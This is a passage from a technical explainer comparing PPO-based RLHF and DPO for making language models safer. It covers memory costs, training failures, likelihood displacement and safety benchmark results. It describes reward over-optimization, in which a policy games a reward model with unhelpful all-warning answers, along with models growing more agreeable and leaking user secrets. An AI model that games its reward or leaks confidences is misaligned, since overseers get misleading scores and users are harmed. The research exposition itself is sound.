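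The two studies also tested different versions of the rival methods. Kim and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF with a smaller batch size to fit their hardware, while Du and colleagues used the released Beaver-v3. For SafeDPO, Du and colleagues skipped the extra supervised training that Kim and colleagues do first. Each study may therefore have made a rival method look weaker than it is. Du and colleagues had no reason to favour Beaver-v3, so its better results are fairly good evidence that a well-trained Safe RLHF model can outperform these direct methods.

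Nguyen and colleagues report that BSO beat Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used PKU-SafeRLHF and the same judges as in Kim and colleagues' main comparison. DeepSeek-V4 also ranked BSO first on the larger model. Nguyen and colleagues present these comparisons only as charts, and they describe tuning BSO's settings but not those of the other methods. On the smaller model, BSO's best setting was only slightly safer than SafeDPO.

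The choice of judge can also mix helpfulness and harmlessness again. Kim et al. and Du et al. both noticed that GPT-4 tends to rate safer answers as more helpful. Human raters told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness found the supervised starting model the most helpful; 87% of its answers were labelled helpful and only 43% safe.

### How much control the multiplier adds

Safe RLHF lets a team adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by changing one number. The team can keep the same reward and cost models, but must train the policy again with PPO before the change affects users. SACPO also has one number to change, and it repeats only a DPO stage. Safe RLHF has a large advantage over ordinary DPO with mixed labels, but this comes mainly from asking raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which teams using either RLHF or DPO can do.

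Direct methods can also have a lambda that shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Kim and colleagues tested PeCAN, a 2024 method by Xinmeng Huang and colleagues that uses extra language models to represent reward and cost. Raising lambda from 0.15 to 1 increased the safety rate from 48% to 88% but lowered helpfulness from 5.4 to 0.9. Raising it further to 3.2 had much less effect, with a safety rate of 91% and helpfulness of 0.6, so a team using PeCAN would have to train several models to find the balance it wants.

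A more specific advantage of Safe RLHF is that the team can set a limit and let training find lambda. The cost model also scores fresh answers from the current policy, so lambda can adjust to new kinds of harmful answer if the cost model detects them. SACPO fixes lambda before training and trains only on the answers in its dataset.

Even so, the limit is hard to interpret. Beaver-v3 used a limit of −3, on a scale that has no fixed relation to the share of dangerous answers. Du and colleagues used 1.495 with a different cost model, and found that raising it to 1.5 improved the helpfulness score from −10.0 to −4.3. These figures should be read with caution, because the harmlessness scores in this test are all far below the one Du and colleagues report for a fixed lambda of 3, although they describe the adaptive version as better. If the model really is this sensitive to the limit, a team could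 predict which way a change would move it, but not how far. The team would have to measure the safety rate after every run, as it would with DPO.

### Changing the balance at generation time

A team can avoid retraining by applying the trade-off while the model is answering. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes LARA, which leaves the base model frozen and balances reward and cost during decoding, the step that selects the answer's words.

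A simpler approach is to generate several answers, score each as reward minus lambda times cost, and show the user the highest-scoring one. Suppose the model gives X and Y equally often and the system generates four answers. With lambda at 0, X scores higher, so the user sees X unless all four answers are Y. That happens one time in 16, so the user sees X 94% of the time. With lambda at 1, Y scores higher, and the user sees X only 6% of the time. A new lambda takes effect on the next question, and the team could set it higher for anonymous users than for a hospital's poison unit.

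This method has to run the reward and cost models for every request, and drawing four answers takes about four times as much computation as drawing one. It also can't help if every answer drawn is unsafe. But it doesn't involve reinforcement learning, so a team using DPO could add it after training the reward and cost models. It works only while the team runs the model itself, because anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the scoring and take the first answer.

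## Running the training: cost, stability and failures

After the team has chosen its data and its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, it has to run the training, which may not produce the policy that the objective describes. The best arguments for DPO concern this stage and rest on its simplicity.

### The case for DPO

A basic DPO run holds two models in memory, the policy and the reference model. PPO can need four, because it adds a reward model and a value function. This matters for safety because runs that need less memory are easier to repeat. If three DPO runs with different random seeds give refusal rates of 90%, 91% and 92%, a drop to 85% after a change in the data is probably real. A team with enough compute for only one run can't tell whether such a drop comes from the data or the seed, and will find it harder to discard a model that fails an audit.

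DPO's dataset is complete before training starts. Reviewers can search it, read samples and keep a copy for a regulator. If the model later gives out dangerous instructions, the team can delete the suspect pairs, train again and compare the results. PPO trains on answers that the policy generates during the run. Each batch depends on all the earlier updates, so a small difference at the start can change all the later training data. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes DPO and its variants as a controlled environment in which developers can quickly test changes to data and settings.

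DPO also has fewer settings to get wrong. A team using it mainly chooses beta, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. PPO adds a limit on the size of each update, the settings of the value function, the number and length of the answers in each round, and sometimes a rule for adjusting the KL penalty. Lambert considers beta easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, although the best value still depends on the model and the data. A badly chosen setting can be a safety problem because the run may still finish with plausible-looking curves.

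The argument most relevant to safety is that PPO, by repeatedly generating answers and scoring them, in effect searches for exploitable mistakes in the reward model. DPO can't do this because it generates nothing during training.

### Memory and computation

The number of models is a poor guide to the memory they need. A frozen model stored in 16-bit numbers takes two bytes per parameter. A model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, because the computer also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. The totals below are for models with 7 billion parameters each and exclude the memory for intermediate calculations and for generating text.

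| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value function | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| Reinforcement learning without a value function | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |

The second row is possible because the answers in DPO's dataset don't change, so the team can compute the reference model's log probabilities once and then unload that model. In this calculation, that saves only 11% of peak memory, rather than the half Lambert states, because training the policy uses most of the memory. PPO can't do this because its answers aren't known until the policy generates them during training.

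The value function accounts for 112 of the 126 extra gigabytes that PPO needs compared with DPO, but it can be much smaller than the policy. At InstructGPT's sizes, with 175 billion parameters in the policy and 6 billion each in the reward model and the value function, PPO would need about 3,260 gigabytes and DPO 3,150, a difference of 3%. For a team with a very large policy, generating text is probably a greater burden than the extra memory, because PPO has to generate answers one token at a time in every round, while DPO can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

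DPO's saving also shrinks if the team trains a reward model anyway, to audit its data or to judge new answers.

### How a PPO run can go wrong

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* how much PPO depends on implementation details. They trained CodeLlama-34B, an open model for programming, on APPS, a collection of coding problems. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 if it didn't. They used no learned reward model, so flaws in one can't explain the results. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved within five attempts, with each row adding one change to the row before.

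| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

After basic PPO, the model solved less than half as many introductory problems as before. Advantage normalization did the most to recover the lost performance. An advantage is the difference between an answer's score and the score the value function predicted, and normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to keep their spread constant. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update. The last version slowly updates the reference model toward the policy, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

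A team that tested its code only on HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset, could easily have missed the problem, because basic PPO seemed to work there. It raised the average score given by a separate reward model from 0.532 to 0.706, and the three changes together brought it only to 0.718.

Because the reference model is updated during training, the logged KL penalty can stay small while the policy moves far from the supervised model that the team originally checked, which makes the run harder to audit. The team should therefore keep the original model and also measure the policy's distance from it.

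A simple, repeatable DPO run can evidently still ruin a model, so these experiments don't show that DPO is the more dependable method. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. After one pass through the data, it solved no problems and often wrote meaningless code. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO solved 22.4%. Repeated rounds of DPO on newly generated programs reached only 3.2%.

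### Reinforcement learning without a value function

Newer algorithms don't use a value function. Two of the best known are group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). In both, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer relative to the others.

Suppose four answers to the cleaning question score 2, 1, 1 and 0. RLOO subtracts from each score the average of the other three, which gives 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Both methods make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, without training a second network. In the 7-billion-parameter example, avoiding that network reduces the memory needed beyond DPO's from 126 gigabytes to 14.

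The division in GRPO can cause trouble when a reward model supplies the scores. If four answers score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, GRPO still gives the highest and lowest 1.41 and −1.41, so a difference that may be pure noise has as much influence as a large one. RLOO gives them 0.013 and −0.013. A team that removes the value function has one fewer network to tune but still has to check how the algorithm treats small differences.

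Reinforcement learning systems have also benefited from work on reasoning models, which developers train mainly by reinforcement learning. Lambert expected this investment to make the software more robust and to confirm reinforcement learning's small lead over DPO in learning from human feedback. His later course slides still list the drawbacks of online methods as more computation, up to four models in memory and greater engineering complexity, but he thinks most laboratories now have the engineers to cope. The practical gap with DPO has probably narrowed more for them than for small teams. Most of the progress has been in running the optimization. Better optimization is nearly always useful when the reward comes from a test that a program either passes or fails. If a model of human preferences supplies the reward, better optimization also finds that model's errors faster.

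### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

Adding a third answer to the cleaning example shows how an RLHF run ends in reward over-optimization. Answer A is the useful warning, answer B gives the dangerous quantities, and the new answer, W, is a long string of warnings without the names of the products that react. The reference model gives A 20% of the time, B 79.9% and W 0.1%.

The reward model scores warnings highly because raters preferred answers that included them, but its training data had no answers that contained only warnings. It gives W a score of 2, A 1 and B 0. People would agree with its scores for A and B but would give W −1. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the team lowers beta, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

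| Beta | KL divergence | A | B | W | Reward model's average score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 40% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 63% | 34% | 2% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 74% | 5% | 20% | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 6.81 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1.99 | −0.98 |

At first, the reward model's mistake hardly matters because W is so rare. Then W becomes the most common response, and the score keeps rising while the true average collapses. The safety rate also keeps improving because W is harmless. A team that watched only the score and the safety rate would choose the model in the last row, which almost never answers the question.

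Measuring overoptimization with human raters would be expensive, because they would have to judge new answers at every stage of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a fixed "gold standard" reward model. They used it to label preference pairs, trained other reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the trained models, and scored the results with the gold standard. The gold-standard score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. The shape of the curve changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model. However, the gold standard was itself a neural network, so it may have missed some of the same flaws as the trained models, and scores from human raters could have started falling sooner.

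It would be useful for a team to know how far its own preference data can safely take a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research mostly took the reward model as given and didn't address this question. Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs but didn't derive an explicit law for its effect. So a team can't look up the safe distance for 33,000 pairs. It has to save copies of the policy throughout the run and have people, or a reward model not used in training, compare them.

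DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model with loopholes to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two other direct methods, IPO and SLiC, letting the policies move different distances from the reference model. As in RLHF, the models got worse when they moved too far, often before training had gone through the dataset once.

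"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" acknowledges that reward hacking isn't well defined for a method with no separate reward to hack. But DPO's implicit reward is learned from a limited number of pairs, and it can be wrong about responses those pairs don't cover. When raters are unanimous, the DPO loss has no minimum, so training keeps widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses long after the model has learned the preference. PPO can exploit loopholes in a separate reward model, but DPO's lack of one doesn't guarantee that it avoids the same result. The paper's experiments stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, so they don't show how severe the effect is in larger models.

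### An answer that nobody rated

Xu and colleagues use a tiny example to argue that DPO can go wrong in ways that PPO can't. The example has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. Nobody has rated answer 3.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
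| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives answer 1 with probability $a$ and answer 2 with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. For any positive $a$, the loss is at its minimum when $b$ is zero. If $a$ is 0.1, for example, the remaining 0.9 can go to an answer that the reference model would never give. PPO can't produce that policy, because the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor, which leaves a probability of zero at zero.

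The example supports a theorem that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. For any reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, the optimal policy has implicit rewards that differ by the same amounts as the model's scores, so it also minimizes the DPO loss. DPO can therefore also produce a policy that exploits a loophole in the reward model. The example completes the proof by showing that DPO has solutions PPO cannot reach.

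This second half depends on the reference model giving answer 3 zero probability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, and the derivation of DPO assumes this. Suppose the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally. The policy with 0.9 on answer 3 still has the lowest possible DPO loss, but now RLHF can produce it too. With beta at 0.1, the reward model only has to score answer 3 higher than answer 1 by 0.61. No pair contains answer 3, so the data don't rule out that score. The two sets of possible policies are then essentially the same, and the theorem no longer shows a difference between the methods.

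PPO favours answer 3 only if the reward model gives it a high score, which the team can look up before training. If answers 1 and 3 score the same, the optimal policy gives answer 3 only 2% of the time, because the KL penalty discourages any larger share. DPO can favour answer 3 without a high score, because its loss is the same whether answer 3 has a probability of 0.02 or 0.9. More raters wouldn't help unless they saw answer 3. If 73% of a very large group preferred answer 1, the pairs would fix the ratio of $a$ to $b$ but not their sum.

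Xu and colleagues also tested this with small networks, using eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of some unrated answers, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unrated answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from raising the probability of those answers.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO training starts from the reference model, so it may not reach a bad solution even if one exists. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the updates lead. Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never". On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

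Their explanation lies in how a language model chooses words. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list for every word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A DPO step changes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. Suppose each list has only two entries, the first for agreement and the second for something else, such as tone:

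| Word | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 80% | 22.5% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | (2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76.9% |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1), which points towards agreement. One step in that direction raises the probability of "Yes" the most. The step still reduces DPO's loss, from 0.69 to 0.60 with beta at 0.1, because "No" is now about 39 times as likely as "Never" instead of five times. Real steps are much smaller, but there are many of them.

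Whether displacement does harm depends on where the probability goes. Users lose nothing if it moves from one good answer to a paraphrase, which Razin and colleagues think often happens in general training. To test a case where displacement matters, they tried to make two models refuse more often. They had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench test set, and marked refusals as better than answers that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to pick the better one.

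DPO on these pairs had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the drop on unseen prompts was similar. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops, because nothing in the training rewarded the models for being helpful.

The models already refused most of these prompts, so for more than 70% of them both answers in the pair were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Training lowers the probability of the rejected refusal. The preferred refusal shares most of its features, so its probability falls too, and compliant answers become more likely. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, the refusal rate also fell. This gives some support to SafeDPO's rule of dropping pairs in which both answers are unsafe, but that rule keeps pairs of two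 refusals.

The warning sign is a fall in the log probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. Lambert's course slides include an example from a real run with OLMo, in which the margin between preferred and rejected answers widened as the preferred ones became less likely. A team can also look for the problem before training. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers are to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

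$$\Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{+},\; \sum_k h_k^{-}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^{+}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k^{+}$ and $h_k^{-}$ are the hidden states at each token of the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher score means more similar answers and a greater risk of displacement. Computing the score takes one run of the model over the dataset. On samples from a general chat dataset, its ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was not a useful predictor.

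Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in the refusal rate and raised it instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rate fell again. The remedy therefore discards at least 85% of this dataset, which would be expensive for a team that had paid people to label it. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer, as in supervised fine-tuning, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. DPO didn't cause the problem when the pairs came from a varied set of models and human raters had labelled them, probably because the answers in each pair differed more. A team would spend less by producing clearly different answers before anyone rates them than by discarding most of the pairs afterwards.

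PPO has some protection against this failure. If "Yes" became more likely during the run, the policy would generate it, the reward model would presumably give it a low score, and the next update would lower its probability.

### What the training logs show

A PPO log records how the reward model scores the answers the model generates during training. An ordinary DPO log covers only the answers in the dataset, so it can look normal while the model's own answers get worse. The table lists patterns to watch for.

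| Method | Pattern in the log | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Score and KL divergence both keep rising | Over-optimization | Have people compare saved copies of the policy |
| RLHF | Score drops well below its starting value | Unstable updates | Check the batch size and the scaling of advantages |
| RLHF | Answers grow longer or more alike | The policy is exploiting a preference for length, or has collapsed onto a few replies | Read samples and audit the reward model for that trait |
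| DPO | Loss falls and preferred answers become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Generate answers to risky prompts and count refusals |
| DPO | Margin keeps widening but accuracy on unseen pairs has stopped improving | Over-optimization | Stop earlier or raise beta |

The DPO team can close most of the gap by pausing every few hundred steps to generate answers to a fixed set of risky prompts. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, counting refusals during training would have exposed the problem. These checks take little compute compared with PPO, which generates answers in every round. The team should decide in advance what result would make them stop the run, because a steadily falling loss makes it tempting to continue.

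### When the methods differ in theory

The guarantee that RLHF and DPO share an optimum lapses when either network can't represent its ideal target. Shi and colleagues work through the cases, assuming unlimited data:

| | The reward model can represent the true rewards | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| The policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

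When the reward model is perfect but the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy available because it scores the answers that the policy can give. DPO instead fits its implicit rewards to the raters' choices, and the policy that matches them best may still perform poorly. Online DPO doesn't remove this disadvantage. When the reward model is limited and the policy is sufficiently flexible, DPO does better, because RLHF loses information when it compresses the choices into scores. If both networks have the same limits, ordinary DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

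Shi and colleagues think the policy is usually harder to get right than the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but a policy generates one token at a time, so its probabilities have to reflect how good the answer is likely to be by the end, given the ways the reference model might continue it.

Shi and colleagues tested the cases on GPT-2-large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and used an existing harmlessness reward model as the ground truth. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they limited the reward model by training only its last layers, online DPO did better. RLHF also did worse when they limited both, apparently because its reward model was the weaker part. These results may also explain why DPO beat PPO in the original 2023 DPO paper, where the reward model was fairly weak,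 according to Shi and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues argue that RLHF needs fewer preference pairs than DPO when data is limited. Suppose an answer has $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the raters, and the team has $n$ pairs. In a two-token task they construct, the reward model's error shrinks like $k\log d/n$ and DPO's like $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, RLHF would need about 14 times fewer pairs, ignoring constants. But this result requires searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical with so many. For a method that a computer can run efficiently, they prove only that the error shrinks like $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Their proof of DPO's minimum error applies once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, where this guarantee is weaker than $d/n$, so it doesn't establish an advantage for RLHF. Their experiments are more persuasive. With between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs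 from PKU-SafeRLHF, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, for both general and safety preferences.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows how badly a limited policy can behave under DPO, even with unlimited accurate data. In its example, the best, middle and worst answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, which multiplies the odds of the middle answer by $e^\theta$ and those of the best by $e^{-\theta}$, so it can't make both more likely at once. In a real network, two answers that share many features can be tied together in a similar way.

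The outcome depends on which pairs the team collected. The table uses a beta of 2 and shows the extreme cases, in which nearly all the pairs are of one kind.

| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.88 |
| DPO, mostly best against middle | 42% | 25% | 33% | 1.09 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 45% | 23% | 32% | 1.13 |

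When most pairs compare the middle answer with the worst, DPO raises $\theta$ to match that gap. This also makes the best answer less likely, and the model ends up worse than it started, even though every label is correct and the optimization is perfect. A real dataset could easily have this imbalance, because comparisons between a decent warning and a dangerous reply are easier to collect than comparisons between a decent warning and an excellent one. A DPO team should therefore count the kinds of comparison in its data as well as check the labels.

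RLHF avoids the problem only because the example assumes accurate rewards. With unlimited data, a reward model can learn the best answer's reward even if only a small share of pairs contain that answer, but it might learn almost nothing about it from a few thousand pairs. The paper's general analysis also assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy near the reference model, whereas DPO's usual beta is small.

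The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data. The offsets absorb the part of the raters' preferences that the policy can't express, and a penalty discourages offsets that would shift the policy away from the RLHF solution. After AuxDPO training on a general chat dataset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The experiments didn't measure safety.

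A team can't check directly whether its policy or its reward model is the limiting part. Shi and colleagues show that the gap between the methods depends on whether the explicit or the implicit reward is better, which the team can estimate by training both on the same pairs and testing them on new ones. The new pairs should include reworded answers and the kinds of comparison that are rare in the training data, because the two rewards are most likely to disagree on these.

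## Testing which method gives the safer model

Since 2024, researchers have run several tests in which they train one model with RLHF and another with DPO, then compare how safely the two respond to risky prompts. The results range from a huge lead for RLHF to a slight lead for DPO, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

### What a fair test holds equal

The PPO and DPO runs should use the same preference pairs and start from the same supervised model, because a model that already refuses most dangerous requests has less to learn. Even then, PPO also trains the model on answers it generates itself, which is a legitimate advantage for a team with a fixed labelling budget.

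Tuning effort is harder to equalize. If researchers try twenty settings for PPO but run DPO once with its defaults, they are comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. A fairer test would give each method the same compute for trial runs and choose settings using prompts that aren't in the final test. The judge should also be independent of the training. Otherwise, it may share errors with PPO's reward model and give higher scores to a policy that exploits them.

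A safety rate is hard to interpret without a measure of helpfulness and a count of needless refusals. Suppose the RLHF model answers 97% of risky prompts safely and refuses 12% of harmless ones, while the DPO model scores 94% and 4%. Neither is clearly better, and a different beta might have given either model the other's scores. The team should therefore train each method at several settings and compare how often the models give harmful answers at the same rate of needless refusals. If customers will fine-tune the model, the team also needs to test whether it stays safe afterwards.

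Detecting a small difference in safety requires many prompts. With 200 risky prompts, safety rates of 95% and 97% differ by only about one standard error. The team would need roughly 770 prompts for that gap to reach two standard errors. This estimate accounts for chance variation in which prompts are chosen, but not for chance variation between training runs.

Testing each prompt once can also mislead, because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, it will refuse all ten out of ten attempts only 35% of the time. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) found that models trained with DPO to refuse disguised attacks had an average refusal rate nearly four times as high as the share of prompts they refused on all ten attempts.

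### The SafeRLHF experiment

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran a safety experiment in which PPO initially beat DPO by 44 percentage points, but the gap later nearly disappeared. They started with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For preference training, they used the SafeRLHF data and merged its helpfulness and safety labels. The more helpful answer in a pair counted as preferred if both were safe, and the safer answer counted as preferred otherwise.

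The Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models scored the results but were not used in training. In the table, helpfulness is measured relative to the project's Beaver model, and a lower harm score is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm score | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (Alpaca) | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra supervised training on safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
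| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra supervised training on safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

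PPO and the first DPO run started from the same model, but the gap between 99.5% and 55.4% may reflect the training data as well as the algorithm. DPO learned entirely from the SafeRLHF answers, which differ from the ones an Alpaca model writes, whereas PPO's policy learned from scores on its own answers.

To reduce the mismatch, Xu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the safe answers in the SafeRLHF data. DPO then reached a safety rate of 71.8%. They attribute the improvement to the better match, but imitating safe answers is also safety training. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a supervised Llama 2 model. If DPO started from that model, it raised the safety rate by about 20 points, compared with 14 for the Alpaca model, and the rest of the improvement came before DPO began.

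The filtering steps show that both safety and helpfulness depend heavily on which pairs the data contain. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO still trains the model to favour one of them. Removing these pairs raised the safety rate to 80.8% and also made the model much more helpful, probably because the safer of two unsafe answers is often less useful. Removing the pairs of two safe answers as well raised the safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell from 2.46 to −2.86. The merged labels had favoured the more helpful answer only in those pairs, so the remaining data trained the model only to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

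In each round of repeated DPO, a learned reward model compared the current model's own answers, DPO trained the model on those comparisons, and the result became the reference model for the next round. The safety rate reached 99.7% after two rounds. All these runs used the same DPO loss function, so the first run's low safety rate came mainly from its starting model and data. The algorithm still mattered, because PPO produced a safe model without any of these fixes. A team that couldn't check its data carefully would have been much better off with PPO.

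Repeated DPO never became as helpful as PPO, possibly because DPO learns only which answer was preferred, while PPO also learns how much the scores differ. The difference could also come from tuning, since Xu and colleagues had worked hard to find what makes PPO perform well.

The same pattern appeared with the older Llama 1 7B. The safety rate was 93.1% for DPO on filtered data, 98.6% for PPO and 100% for repeated DPO, but PPO was the most helpful. When GPT-4 compared PPO with ordinary DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, it preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over repeated DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

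The SafeRLHF figures probably overstate how safe the best models were. The judges came from the project that supplied the preference data, which may have inflated the scores of both PPO and repeated DPO. The results also don't count needless refusals separately, so repeated DPO's low helpfulness could equally be due to excessive refusals or vague answers.

### General preference data

Many teams train on broad preference data and hope that safety improves too. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether it does on Llama 7B and three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, then ran PPO and DPO separately from the resulting checkpoint. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs, and it ranked unseen pairs correctly 69% of the time.

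The two methods gave similar results on all five of the qualities they measured:

| Quality | How they tested it | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Completing sentences likely to draw offensive text | Negligible |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing or disagreeing with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Ethics | Recognising that 983 described actions are wrong | Missed cases fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
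| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions about common falsehoods | Accuracy fell by about a quarter |
| Privacy | Keeping a secret the user has just shared | Leaks rose by 12% |

Supervised training caused most of the increase in stereotypes and most of the loss of truthfulness, before PPO or DPO began. It also made the models slightly more toxic. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so models trained to imitate the preferred answers still learned from some toxic text. During PPO and DPO, the models learned from the contrast within each pair, which reversed much of this increase in toxicity. Only the privacy leaks came mainly from preference training. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the data to comply with the user's latest request, even when that request was to reveal the secret.

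The apparent improvement in ethics may not be real. In the ethics test, the model had to say whether an action was against human morality, and the correct answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, it had to say whether it agreed with a biased statement, and yes was always wrong. A model that had become more inclined to say yes would therefore do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, as these models did. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotype result to a growing tendency to agree with users.

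They also used influence functions to estimate how much each training example had contributed to the changes. These functions approximate how a model's loss would change if one example were given more weight. They could trace an example's influence directly to the language model with DPO, but only as far as the reward model with PPO, because PPO doesn't train the policy on the preference pairs. A team using DPO may therefore find it easier to work out which pairs caused an unwanted behavior, although it would have to delete them and retrain to be sure.

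*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a larger comparison, found a small safety advantage for PPO. It used the same base models and data for both methods, with up to 60,908 examples from each of several preference datasets. On average, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, 2.9 higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO also improved on the supervised model in some cases where DPO didn't, such as with data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The average differences are much smaller than the 44-point gap in the SafeRLHF experiment.

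### A comparison from 2026

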